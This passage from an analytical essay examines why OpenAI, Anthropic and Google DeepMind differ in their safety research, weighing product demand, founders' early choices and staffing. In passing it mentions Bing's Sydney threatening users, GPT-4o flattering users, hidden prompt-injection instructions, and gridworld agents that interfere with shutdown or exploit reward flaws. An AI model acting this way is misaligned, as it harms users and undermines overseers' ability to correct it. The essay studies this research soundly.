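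Habryka's other evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and threatened users in early 2023. Habryka thought a system so erratic had little commercial future, and that Sydney showed what a chatbot was like without reinforcement learning from human feedback. But the claim that Microsoft had skipped this training was an outside observer's guess.

Habryka also estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano was willing to accept this as 2 to 5 per cent of a broad total of $200–500 billion, and thought an increase of that size might bring very powerful AI one or two weeks closer. Someone worried about speeding up AI may find a week or two tolerable, but $10 billion would pay for a great deal of safety research. Feedback training could therefore have transformed the funding of work on human feedback even if it had almost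 no effect on when powerful AI arrives.

The dates suggest that product synergy explains the growth of this category better than its origin. In 2017 the technique trained simple agents with no commercial use. By the period the 2024 count covers, all three companies were building assistants around it.

### Ngo's argument about the word "safety"

Ngo goes further and concludes from this history that the line between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. Safety researchers used to say they wanted to advance alignment faster than capabilities. But whether a project does this depends on what would have happened without it, and people can usually imagine an alternative that makes their own project look helpful.

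In the comments on the essay, Ngo outlines how the standard for what counts as alignment research loosened. Feedback training was supposed to prepare for research that directly tackles the hard parts of alignment, and larger language models were supposed to make feedback training possible. Each step had a plausible argument, but by the end "alignment" included building the most powerful models in the world.

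One common argument was that making progress now is safer than leaving "overhangs", improvements that are available but unused, because someone may later adopt many of them at once and cause a dangerous jump in ability. Ngo replies that safety researchers applied this argument to whatever they happened to be speeding up, and each assumed that some other bottleneck would slow AI down later. If enough people reasoned this way, few bottlenecks would be left.

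If Ngo is right, products can make a safety category larger without changing what anyone works on. A team that improves a chatbot may call its project alignment, and a count of safety papers will then include it. If Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind was right that the 2024 count defined its human feedback category more broadly than its interpretability category, part of human feedback's lead may come from labelling.

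Benchmark results provide some evidence for the overlap. *Safetywashing* tested safety benchmarks, and a co-author reported in the comments that about half of them were highly correlated with general capabilities, including benchmarks for alignment with human preferences. More capable models scored better on the correlated benchmarks, so a lab could report progress on safety just by training a stronger model. However, the correlation doesn't show that the labs chose their research for this reason.

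Much of Ngo's case rests on personal recollection and guesses about motives, and Ngo revised parts of it in response to criticism. Ngo withdrew a complaint that Amodei would not hold back an influential paper on how models improve with size, after a commenter cited evidence that OpenAI had delayed it for about six months. Another commenter noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's most pessimistic founders, had praised an early OpenAI paper on training models to summarise text from human feedback. Yudkowsky particularly liked that its researchers had predicted how the method would fail if pushed too far and then measured the failure. Ngo found this surprising and moved slightly towards the view that the work had been a reasonable bet at the time.

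Christiano defended feedback training by arguing that it builds skills researchers will need for any later alignment method, even a very different one. He added that if safety researchers avoided every problem whose solution might make AI more useful, they might end up doing no engineering, and would then struggle to put their ideas into practice. He also expected other people to develop the technique before long. One critic answered that, in that case, the safety benefit must be close to zero as well. Christiano replied that it still matters when a technique arrives and in what form.

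Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on supervising very capable AI, gave Ngo a scientific reason for starting with the simple method. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the debating helped or whether the human judgements alone produced the result. Marks also thinks that alignment progress will almost inevitably help sales, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. On this view, safety and commerce overlap because of the nature of the technology, whatever the labs' motives.

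### Do different businesses produce different safety research?

So far, product synergy helps to explain why one category is large across the industry. It can explain why labs differ only if it works differently from lab to lab, and their businesses do differ. Anthropic sells mainly to companies and software developers. OpenAI has a huge consumer chatbot. Google puts its models into search and many other products and earns most of its money from advertising. Meta also earns most of its money from advertising, but became known in AI for the Llama models, whose weights anyone could download.

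Different products create different safety problems. A company that lets an AI agent read its files needs the agent to ignore malicious instructions hidden in a document. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have teenagers and people in distress among them, and it may flatter them. A search engine has to give true answers. A developer that releases a model's weights can't monitor how the model is used or withdraw it later, so it has to build safeguards into the model or supply separate tools for others to run.

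Some work from 2025 fits these expectations. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it had made the model too flattering, and later consulted mental health specialists on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress. Anthropic tested its browser agent against instructions hidden in web pages before offering it widely. Google DeepMind described how it defends Gemini against similar attacks in emails and documents, and Meta released LlamaFirewall, a free set of filters that developers can add to their own AI systems.

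But these examples are hand-picked, and they also show how much the businesses have in common. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were all working on the problem of hidden instructions because they all expected AI agents to read material from strangers.

GPT-4o can also be interpreted in more than one way. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* (2026) blames the model's faults on training that aimed to increase user engagement. If that is correct, the consumer business created a safety problem, and the later safety work was partly meant to fix it. But this would not show that OpenAI's other safety research serves the same business.

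The year 2022 offers a better test because the three labs were in very different commercial positions. OpenAI had been selling access to its models since 2020, Anthropic had no product, and DeepMind was a research group inside Google with no chatbot of its own. Yet all three published major work that year on training assistants from human feedback. If current sales determined safety research, OpenAI should have been well ahead. Anthropic and DeepMind may have been hoping for future sales, but they may also have done this work because researchers who had joined them from OpenAI brought the method with them.

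Products don't easily explain Anthropic's lead in interpretability either. Companies that buy access to Claude have some reason to want explanations of a model's behaviour, but so do the hospitals, banks and governments that buy from Google.

Labs with similar products could still differ in how firmly their managers insist that safety work be useful. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, has reportedly said that the company heavily favours safety work that also increases capabilities. This would be direct evidence of product synergy from inside a lab, but it comes from another person's summary in an online discussion, which doesn't quote Gao or give examples. The preference would also have to be stronger at OpenAI than at its rivals to explain a difference between their research mixes, and the summary doesn't cover those rivals.

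### What product synergy leaves unexplained

This explanation works least well for projects with no visible use in a product. Delaney and colleagues saw little commercial reason to build deliberately misaligned test models, because these may alarm the public and help a plaintiff show that the company knew of a danger. Yet Anthropic's researchers pioneered this work, and Delaney and colleagues thought the company might continue it despite its incentives. In the calculation at the start of this section, such a project has a *B* of zero or less, so the company must have some other reason to do it.

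Safety research with no product use can gain one later, so a category can grow for commercial reasons that weren't apparent when the research began. For example, methods for controlling untrusted AI had no obvious commercial value while models mainly answered questions. They become more valuable once a company wants AI agents to write its code and run its computers, because good controls may let it use a model it can't fully trust.

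The product synergy explanation also predicts gaps in safety research. A commenter on Ngo's essay argued that companies will fix the faults customers and executives can see, with or without help from people who care about catastrophe. Customers can't yet see faults that would appear only in far more capable systems, so methods aimed at those faults, such as debate, may get less attention.

Researchers whose work helps sell products can still be motivated by safety. Ngo comes close to denying this. Some people at DeepMind had argued that language models were a safer route to powerful AI than reinforcement learning. Safety researchers at all three labs then built large language models and applied reinforcement learning to them, which Ngo takes as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. But a person could reasonably fear an agent trained entirely by reinforcement learning much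 more than a language model that receives a little of it at the end of training. Ngo also doesn't remember who first made the argument, so the people who made it may not be the ones who built the systems.

The calculation shows why the inference fails more generally. A lab with 24 people in a category useful to its product may have 12 of them because of the product and still want the other 12 for safety alone. Career choices give some evidence about individuals' motives. Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, both left OpenAI for a small organisation doing theoretical alignment research, which would be a strange choice for people interested mainly in products. Ngo replied that people give up less by leaving after a few years at a lab, when the job has already provided most of its benefits.

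Marks proposed a more practical check: whether it would be good for every AI developer to know about the work. Someone who mainly wants their own company to win should prefer to keep a useful method secret, while someone who mainly wants AI to be safe should usually want rivals to have it. Marks admitted to publishing less than before, because some of the work was routine and some involved confidential details of how Anthropic trains its models. Some of it also made the models more valuable, so publishing it would have meant a fight with colleagues who cared more about the commercial race.

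## Do founders' backgrounds and early choices set the mix for years?

The people who were at the labs early may explain why researchers began training models from human feedback, which demand for products can't. Founders and first researchers begin with problems they already know how to work on. Their projects then leave behind software, expertise and a pool of likely recruits, which make it easier to continue the same kind of work than to start another. Through this path dependence, a lab's safety research mix could still reflect what a few people chose ten years ago, even if those people have left.

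### Why an early choice might last

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations keep features of the period in which they were founded, a process later researchers named imprinting. Bryant (2014) says a company's structure, culture, identity, networks and routines typically persist from its founding. Companies are easiest to shape at the start, but they can also develop lasting habits at a later turning point, such as a stock market listing.

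A later manager could cancel an old programme, so something must explain why imprinting lasts. One possible explanation is expertise. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1990 that a company can recognise and use outside knowledge only if its staff already know something related. They called this ability absorptive capacity. A lab with no interpretability researchers may not see why a new interpretability result matters, or may be unable to reproduce it. In a fast-moving field, the lab then falls further behind and finds the subject even harder to enter.

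The economist W. Brian Arthur put a similar idea into mathematical form in 1989. Arthur studied competing technologies that become more valuable as more people adopt them, and showed that small accidents in the order of adoption can decide which one wins, even if another would have been better in the long run. The reasoning carries over to a lab if each project makes the next one of its kind easier. Let *v* be the value of a first project in a category, *n* the number of projects the lab has already done there, and *r* the amount that each of these adds to the value of the next:

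value of the next project = *v* + *r* × *n*

Suppose *v* is 30 for both human feedback and interpretability, and *r* is 1. For a lab that has done 20 feedback projects and 5 interpretability projects, the next feedback project is worth 50 and the next interpretability project is worth 35. New evidence then convinces the lab that interpretability matters more than it thought, which raises *v* for interpretability to 40. The next interpretability project is now worth 45, so the lab stays with human feedback. It would switch only if *v* for interpretability rose above 45. An outsider watching the mix would see no change when the lab's beliefs changed, and might see a sudden shift later.

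The advantage can also disappear. If a new kind of AI makes the lab's feedback software and know-how useless, *n* in effect drops from 20 to 0, and the lab has a reason to switch even though its beliefs about danger haven't changed. Researchers also tend to solve the easiest problems first, so the remaining ones are harder. Early choices last only where the benefits of experience outweigh this added difficulty.

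### What happened at other young companies

The best evidence that founders' choices persist comes from ordinary technology companies. In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) studied Silicon Valley firms that were at most ten years old and had at least ten employees when they entered the sample. Interviewers asked a founder of each firm what organisational model, or "blueprint", they had in mind at the start, and asked the current chief executive about the present one. The researchers coded the answers by why employees stay, how the company coordinates and controls their work, and how it selects them. They then followed the firms until June 2001.

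They compared two kinds of upheaval, a change to the founder's blueprint and the appointment of an outsider as chief executive. Among the 154 firms in the analysis of failure, those that changed their blueprint were more likely to fail, while a new chief executive from outside made little difference. *When (Organizational) Change Hurts*, a summary of the research for managers by Hsu, Baron and colleagues, reports that firms that changed the blueprint were three times more likely to fail. Both changes slowed the growth of market value among the 42 firms that went public after sampling.

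But a company may also change its blueprint because it is already in trouble. Hannan told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2007) that companies often changed how they managed employees to cut costs, sometimes under pressure from investors during a financial crunch. It is therefore harder to tell how much of the extra failure came from the change itself. The blueprints also concerned employment, not research topics. The most relevant part for AI labs is how employees are selected, since a lab that keeps hiring the same kind of researcher will probably keep doing the same kind of research.

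In *Labor Pains*, an earlier analysis of the same project, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) found that changing the blueprint raised staff turnover, mostly among the most senior employees, and that the turnover then hurt the company's performance. They interpreted this as senior employees becoming disenchanted. If they are right, a wave of senior departures can be a sign that leaders have already changed direction, as well as a cause of later change.

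Early employees may matter almost as much as founders. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) studied premature deaths, which usually have nothing to do with a company's business. Losing an employee who had joined in the first year reduced a start-up's revenue and employment for at least ten years, while losing a later employee had only a small and temporary effect. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), which also uses premature deaths, finds that losing a founder increases staff turnover, and more so in older and larger start-ups. A founder's influence over who stays therefore doesn't seem to fade as the company grows.

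But founders don't necessarily keep a company on its first course. Kim and Kim (2024), in *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, found that American start-ups generally became less likely to change after a founder left. Founders may be unusually able to gather the people and money that a change requires. The result is a correlation, but it casts some doubt on the idea that the first programmes last because the founders are still there to defend them. Programmes may instead last because tools, routines and expertise keep them going once nobody has the authority to replace them.

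### DeepMind's games and simulated worlds

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and video game designer before taking a doctorate in neuroscience, and Legg had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. The company became known for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. Games suited this method because they have a clear score and an agent can play them millions of times. One DeepMind program learned to play dozens of Atari games from screen images, and another, AlphaGo, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

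Richard Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018. In *What just happened?*, he writes that the few people there who thought seriously about artificial general intelligence (AGI) believed it would require some kind of body, if only a virtual one. Legg had recently set up two teams that took AGI unusually seriously, the technical AGI safety team and the AGI team. The AGI team, which some of Ngo's friends nicknamed the "danger team", trained agents to control characters in simulations. For a while it was building Gaia, a huge virtual world where agents were supposed to become intelligent by hunting and eating one another, in a rough imitation of evolution. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it.

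Both teams struggled to recruit. The AGI team was mostly research engineers, because few research scientists wanted to work on AGI. The safety team mainly hired people without a conventional machine-learning background. Ngo says that Hassabis held almost all the executive power and that Legg seemed somewhat sidelined. So the safety team existed because of a founder, but it did not represent the founders' main research interests.

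Those interests are easier to see in its methods. In 2017, Jan Leike, Legg and other DeepMind researchers published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of tiny games in which an agent moves around a grid. Each game posed one safety problem, such as whether the agent would interfere with an attempt to switch it off or exploit a flaw in its reward. Two standard reinforcement learning agents failed to solve the problems satisfactorily. The problems came from worries about advanced AI, but studying them in games is what one would expect at DeepMind. In 2019, Leike, Ngo and Miljan Martic worked on training virtual characters to follow written instructions, using imitation and human feedback. As far as Ngo recalls, even DeepMind's work on language took place inside game-like worlds at the time.

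The same culture produced a lot of research on game theory and interacting agents. In a 2017 experiment by Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, two agents gathered apples and could briefly knock each other out of the game with a beam. They learned to do this more often when apples were scarce. But the count by Delaney and colleagues has no papers in the multi-agent safety category, partly because of how it treated titles and authors, and Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan leaves out most multi-agent harm. If a lab's founding interests carried over directly into its safety research, DeepMind should have led the industry in this area.

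The plan's omission suggests that path dependence works within teams more than across a whole company. DeepMind had the expertise, but much of it was outside the group that wrote the safety plan. To use that expertise, the safety team would have had to hire from the game theory group or persuade its members to study different questions.

### OpenAI's early work on preferences

OpenAI's founders had a fairly similar technical outlook to DeepMind's, so an observer in 2016 could not have predicted from their backgrounds that the two companies' safety work would differ much. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, specialised in reinforcement learning. One of the company's first releases, in 2016, was Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for training agents, and it later trained a team of agents to play the video game Dota 2.

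At first, OpenAI's and DeepMind's safety research did not differ much. The two labs collaborated on the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. The paper's agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots, which made it a natural safety project for researchers who already worked on reinforcement learning.

The early safety staff then gave OpenAI a more definite direction. Paul Christiano led its alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on human feedback, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board he joined in 2026. Dario Amodei ran the safety team. By about 2018, Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Leike had each proposed a method, centred on human judgement, for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Christiano proposed iterated amplification and Irving proposed debate. Leike, then still at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward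 modelling, in which people train AI assistants from feedback, use them to judge the work of more capable systems, and repeat the process with still more capable ones.

These people only loosely fit the pattern that Choi and colleagues found. OpenAI opened in December 2015, so someone who arrived in 2017 was not a first-year employee. But they were early members of its safety effort, and their programme continued after they left. Amodei, Irving and Christiano had all gone by the time OpenAI published InstructGPT in early 2022, although some of the research behind it dated from before their departures.

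The engineering lasted better than the theory. Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on supervising very capable AI, and neither went far. Arthur's model would predict this if experience helps more in engineering than in theory. Software for collecting ratings and training on them makes the next experiment easier to run, while an unfinished theory helps the next researcher less. Product synergy predicts the same result, because the engineering also improved the models that OpenAI sold. OpenAI's history between 2017 and 2022 is consistent with path dependence but can't show how much of the work path dependence explains.

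### DeepMind's turn to language models

DeepMind is a better test because its main research programme changed while its founders were still in charge. Its most senior scientists had strong views about which algorithms would lead to AGI, and Ngo says the company paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2, OpenAI's first large language models. Hassabis thought language had limited value without "grounding", a connection between words and the physical world.

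Irving, newly arrived from OpenAI, argued the opposite. In a passage Ngo quotes from Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, Irving reproduced for new colleagues a paper written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough". The paper argued that people are grounded in the world and that a model can pick up much of what they know from what they write. Irving also knew that OpenAI had already built unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. Mallaby says Irving couldn't tell DeepMind this explicitly but warned that it needed to do better. DeepMind began work on its own model, Gopher, in 2020.

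Cohen and Levinthal's idea fits the episode well. OpenAI had published its work on GPT-2, but DeepMind lacked senior people who knew the work well enough to judge how far it would go, and it gained one by hiring Irving. But OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and its abilities might have convinced DeepMind within a year or two even without him. Mallaby's account shows that Irving affected the timing, but it can't show that DeepMind would otherwise have stayed with simulated worlds.

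DeepMind's mix of safety research changed less than its methods did. In 2019, members of its safety team were using human feedback to train characters in a virtual world. By 2022, DeepMind was using human feedback to train the chatbot Sparrow. The models and tools had changed, but both projects belong to the same category. A record of categories alone would therefore miss one of the largest changes of method in the company's history.

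DeepMind's latest change of leadership may allow another test of path dependence. In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over daily control of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and become its chair. Kavukcuoglu had been there for 13 years, started its deep learning team and helped lead the Atari work. Path dependence predicts little change in the safety mix, since the new head comes from the same research culture and the safety researchers remain. If the mix did change quickly, the hand-over would be an obvious possible cause, so a period of stable leadership is a cleaner test.

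### OpenAI's reorganised safety teams

OpenAI has kept two of its founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, at the top while repeatedly rearranging its safety staff.

| Date | Team | Change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Superalignment | OpenAI creates the team |
| May 2024 | Superalignment | OpenAI dissolves it after both leaders leave |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | OpenAI disperses it after its leader resigns |
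| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | OpenAI moves its seven staff to other teams |
| July 2026 | Safety Systems and other safety teams | They begin reporting to a vice-president of research and safety |
| July 2026 | Preparedness | The *Financial Times* reports its closure; OpenAI denies it |

Ilya Sutskever, another founder, and Leike, who had moved to OpenAI in 2021, led Superalignment. They aimed to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, partly by building an AI system that could do alignment research. OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured. In the team's best-known experiment, a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the training of GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising something smarter than themselves. GPT-4 then performed at roughly the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor.

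Leike resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the 20 per cent of computing power it was promised.

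Path dependence could explain the closure if the programme ended because the people who carried it left. But by Leike's account, priorities changed before the departures, as *Labor Pains* would predict. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave Fortune (2024) a similar account in August, estimating that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Kokotajlo dated part of the change to November 2023, when Altman returned after a brief dismissal and three board members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. If that is right, the founders who remained did more to change the safety effort than to preserve it, which would fit Kim and Kim's findings about start-ups.

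The next two closures are weaker evidence about the research mix. Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team mainly advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI, so little of its work would fall into the usual technical categories. After Brundage resigned, Fortune (2024) reported that some of the team's work would move to OpenAI's chief economist.

The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is well documented, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI abandoned a category of technical research. Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead the team. Despite the team's name, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes its purpose as promoting the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. OpenAI had a separate alignment team, with its own research blog and job advertisements, which outlived Mission Alignment. Some press reports nonetheless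 treated Mission Alignment as the successor to Superalignment, and *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026) calls Achiam the former head of OpenAI's alignment team. A spokesperson said the seven people who moved were doing similar work elsewhere.

The reorganisation of July 2026 affected more researchers. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research leader. Chen said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and products, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a release. Either effect could alter the mix. Researchers who work alongside the people building the next model may focus on that model's faults and spend less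 time on problems that only a later model would have.

Accounts conflict over what happened to Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had closed it and divided responsibility for biological and cyber risks among existing teams. OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not disbanded the team, and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Both accounts describe work divided by subject, but they disagree about whether Preparedness is still a team. Neither includes the number of people on each subject before and after, so they don't show whether the research mix changed.

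The timing fits imprinting in one respect, because OpenAI was preparing to list on the stock market and companies may take on new lasting habits during such transitions. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes Brockman as building a new leadership team to win business customers from Anthropic. If the safety structure of 2026 is still in place in 2031, researchers may come to treat the listing as a formative period like the company's founding.

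### What would count against path dependence

If a lab quickly changed its safety research mix while keeping the same leaders and staff, that would refute this explanation, at least for that lab. The change would have to be in effort, such as staff time or computing power, because a lab can rename a team without changing its work. It would also have to happen without a shock that destroys the value of old skills, as language models did for some of DeepMind's work on virtual worlds. If the lab had just revised its view of the dangers, the change would support the threat-model explanation.

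The creation of Superalignment could have changed OpenAI's research mix suddenly without new leaders. Both of the team's leaders already worked at OpenAI, and a fifth of the company's computing power would have been a very large commitment. But OpenAI seems never to have delivered it. The research also stayed in a familiar area. Delaney and colleagues place the experiment with GPT-2 and GPT-4 in the human feedback category, where OpenAI's alignment work had begun.

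The spread of tests for dangerous abilities is a stronger challenge to founder imprinting. All three labs took up this work in the early 2020s, although none had started with it. Of the big bets that Google DeepMind's safety team listed in 2024, only better oversight has an obvious origin in the team's earlier work on human feedback. Founder imprinting does little to explain why the team also took up ability tests and interpretability, or why rival labs with different histories adopted the tests at about the same time.

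However, the team reported that it had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent by August 2024, nearly doubling in total. A growing team can add categories without taking anyone off the old ones. Path dependence should therefore be weakest in years of rapid hiring and easiest to see when a lab has to cut one programme to fund another.

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers are a smaller example, with less visible turnover. They had invested heavily in their main technique, but that did not stop them from leaving it for work such as the Gemini probes when its results disappointed them. They remained interpretability researchers, however, so a count by category would show no change. A research interest also survived a change of subject matter when Anthropic's interpretability team took up Chris Olah's earlier work on image models.

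### Separating backgrounds from beliefs

Even if a lab's research mix never changed, that would not prove that its founders' backgrounds explain the mix better than their fears do. People tend to study what they think is important, then start companies with others who agree. A founder's earlier research may therefore come from the same belief that later shapes the lab's research. Legg was giving talks about the danger of AGI before DeepMind existed and went on to start its safety team, so an explanation of that choice should include his belief about the danger as well as his background.

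Christiano's career helps a little in separating the influence of background from that of beliefs about how AI will develop. Christiano's early alignment research included several papers on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and choose. Someone who knew only that background would have expected more theory to follow. But Christiano came to think that AGI might arrive through existing methods, without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence, a possibility Christiano called "prosaic AGI". If so, researchers could usefully test safety techniques on the systems they already had. Christiano then joined OpenAI and worked on human feedback. Here a belief about how AI would develop outweighed background, and only afterwards became part of OpenAI's early expertise.

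Founders' backgrounds can also shape their threat models. Someone who has spent years training agents in games will easily imagine an agent that cheats to raise its score, and may give that danger more weight than a social scientist would. DeepMind's gridworlds included this problem. The founders' technical interests may have affected the research mix by shaping the threat model. If so, an analyst who treats the two as competing explanations will attribute to one an effect that both produced.

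Delaney and colleagues note that all three labs began with reducing large-scale risks from AI as an important aim, so founding motives do little to explain why their research mixes differ. Only more specific beliefs about how AI might cause disaster could distinguish the founders.

Research on ordinary start-ups shows how badly simple comparisons can mislead here. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx found that replacing a founder improved performance, even though companies whose investors replaced a founder did worse in a simple comparison. Investors may replace founders mostly at companies that are already struggling, so Ewens and Marx studied replacements that followed from legal changes in 14 American states, which affected how easily a company could hire an outside executive. Nobody can repeat this analysis for safety research with only three labs, whose safety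 leaders often leave because of disagreements over the research itself.

Comparing people with similar backgrounds but different beliefs can help separate the effects of the two. In 2019, Leike told DeepMind's safety team that AGI might be about six years away, for reasons similar to Amodei's view that existing methods would keep improving with more computing power. Ngo recalls that almost nobody at DeepMind except Legg was sympathetic. Leike and those colleagues had the same employer and many of the same tools, so their disagreement can't have come from the lab's history alone. Two years later Leike left for OpenAI, which had bet more heavily on large models. By then DeepMind was building them too, so we can't tell from this comparison whether Leike moved because of his forecast or because he was drawn to a familiar research programme.

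## Do labs choose the work they can staff and do best?

A lab can publish interpretability research only if it employs people who can do it, and the best of them can choose where to work. Staffing could therefore shape a lab's safety research mix even if its executives have no firm view about which danger is greatest. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, wrote in 2022 that researchers largely drove OpenAI's research directions. If labs generally work this way, their mixes reflect their researchers' interests more than any company-wide assessment of risk.

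### Who sets the agenda

Sam Altman seemed to confirm Hilton's account three years later. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked how one employee's unusual way of thinking affected the work Altman gave him. Altman replied, "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything," and then made the remark about researchers that Arb Research later quoted. But Altman was talking about researchers in general, not safety staff, and a chief executive who rarely assigns tasks may have managers who do. Earlier in the interview, he said that hiring well means finding effective people, getting clear on the goal and letting them pursue it, which still gives management a say in the goal.

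Researchers may choose their own projects, but executives also decide which areas of research continue and how many resources they get. OpenAI has abandoned video generation because its leaders believe its main language models are the right technology to invest in, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. The company's Superalignment safety team reportedly never received the computing power OpenAI had promised, even though the team had two senior leaders who wanted to do the work.

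Scarce skills give some researchers unusual power. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes a small group of elite scientists, some with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, who have openly challenged their employers. OpenAI's Greg Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI towards working with state lawmakers on regulation, although a company spokesperson said its policy was driven by what it was seeing in its own technology. These disputes weren't about how to divide safety research, but a scientist who can influence a company's lobbying can probably also refuse an unwelcome project. Most safety researchers, however, have less bargaining power than the people Curi describes.

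Even a lab run entirely by its researchers could choose its mix of safety research out of fear of catastrophe, because people often enter the field to work on the danger that worries them most. The mix would then reflect the employees' threat models rather than the company's, so it could change when a few people left, even if nobody had changed their mind about the risks.

### What it costs to change a researcher's topic

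Executives have a financial reason to let researchers choose. In 2004, the economist Scott Stern studied biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had several job offers. Some offers were for jobs with more room to do science, and Stern asked whether these paid less. The Harvard economist Kyle Myers, in *The Economics of Science* (2024), sets out the model behind the study. A scientist of ability *γ* earns a wage of *γ* in a job without science. In a job with science, the wage is

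*γ* + *γ*(*φβ* − *α*)

Here *β* is how much the employer gains from the science, *φ* is the scientist's share of that gain, and *α* is how much the scientist enjoys the work. If *β* is 0.4, *φ* is 0.25 and *α* is 0.3, someone of ability 100 could earn 100 in the ordinary job or 80 in the scientific one, so doing science means giving up a fifth of their pay.

Stern compared the job offers that each person received, which holds ability constant, and found that the more scientific jobs paid less. Comparing salaries across different people could hide this, because if employers offer scientific jobs mainly to the most able candidates, those jobs will seem to pay better. The result held when he left out offers from universities, but it depended on comparing offers made to the same person.

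At an AI lab, freedom to choose a topic may work the same way. A lab that wants an interpretability specialist to work on robustness may have to pay more, or risk losing that person to a rival that will let them stay on interpretability. The comparison is loose because Stern's biologists chose between kinds of job, not topics. Many safety researchers also care about their topic because they think it will prevent a disaster. In the model, that conviction would be part of *α*, along with simple enjoyment.

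Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to change what scientists study. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, lets scientists propose nearly any project but also sets aside money for calls for applications on particular topics. Myers studied 453 of these calls from 2006 to 2009, typically worth $2–3 million each, using a text-matching program to score how close each call was to a scientist's earlier publications, and then examined which scientists applied.

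The main difficulty was that more funding attracts more competitors, which discourages some scientists from applying, so a simple analysis underestimates the effect of money. Myers first estimated how many competitors each scientist would expect, then estimated the effects of money and similarity with that expectation held constant.

Getting a scientist to move one standard deviation further from past work took about four times as much expected funding. The abstract of an earlier version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives this as an extra $1 million a year and describes the change as "a qualitatively small difference". In one of Myers's examples, a team has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between the team next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and testing a vaccine against the monkey relative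 of HIV.

When researchers decided whether to apply for a grant, the topic's similarity to their past work mattered far more than the money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. When funding did lead researchers to change direction, the change lasted beyond the funded project.

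AI researchers can probably change topics more easily than biologists, who may need new instruments that cost more than $100,000 each. An interpretability researcher who turns to robustness can use much the same computers and programming tools. A lab can also end an employee's project, whereas an NIH applicant can ignore a special call and apply for ordinary funding. But Myers attributes the difficulty of switching partly to scientists' preferences and to the way specialised knowledge limits the ideas they can find and judge, and those obstacles also exist in AI.

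Researchers who change topics may produce less influential work. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined millions of papers and patents and found that impact fell steeply the further scientists and inventors moved from their earlier work. A lab that transfers ten people from interpretability to robustness should therefore expect less from them at first than from ten robustness specialists. It may prefer to change its mix by hiring, and the mix would then depend on who is available.

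### Where new researchers come from

Many people now enter safety research through short, selective programmes. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) describes MATS as the largest and best-known programme for technical work. MATS participants spend 12 weeks on a project with a mentor, typically from a major lab, and many later get jobs at labs. They receive $1,250 a week to live on and $2,000 a week for computing. LASR Labs in London runs 13-week team projects on specific threat models and loss of control. ARENA, also in London, offers engineers a four-to-five-week course, and its public materials cover interpretability, reinforcement learning and model evaluations.

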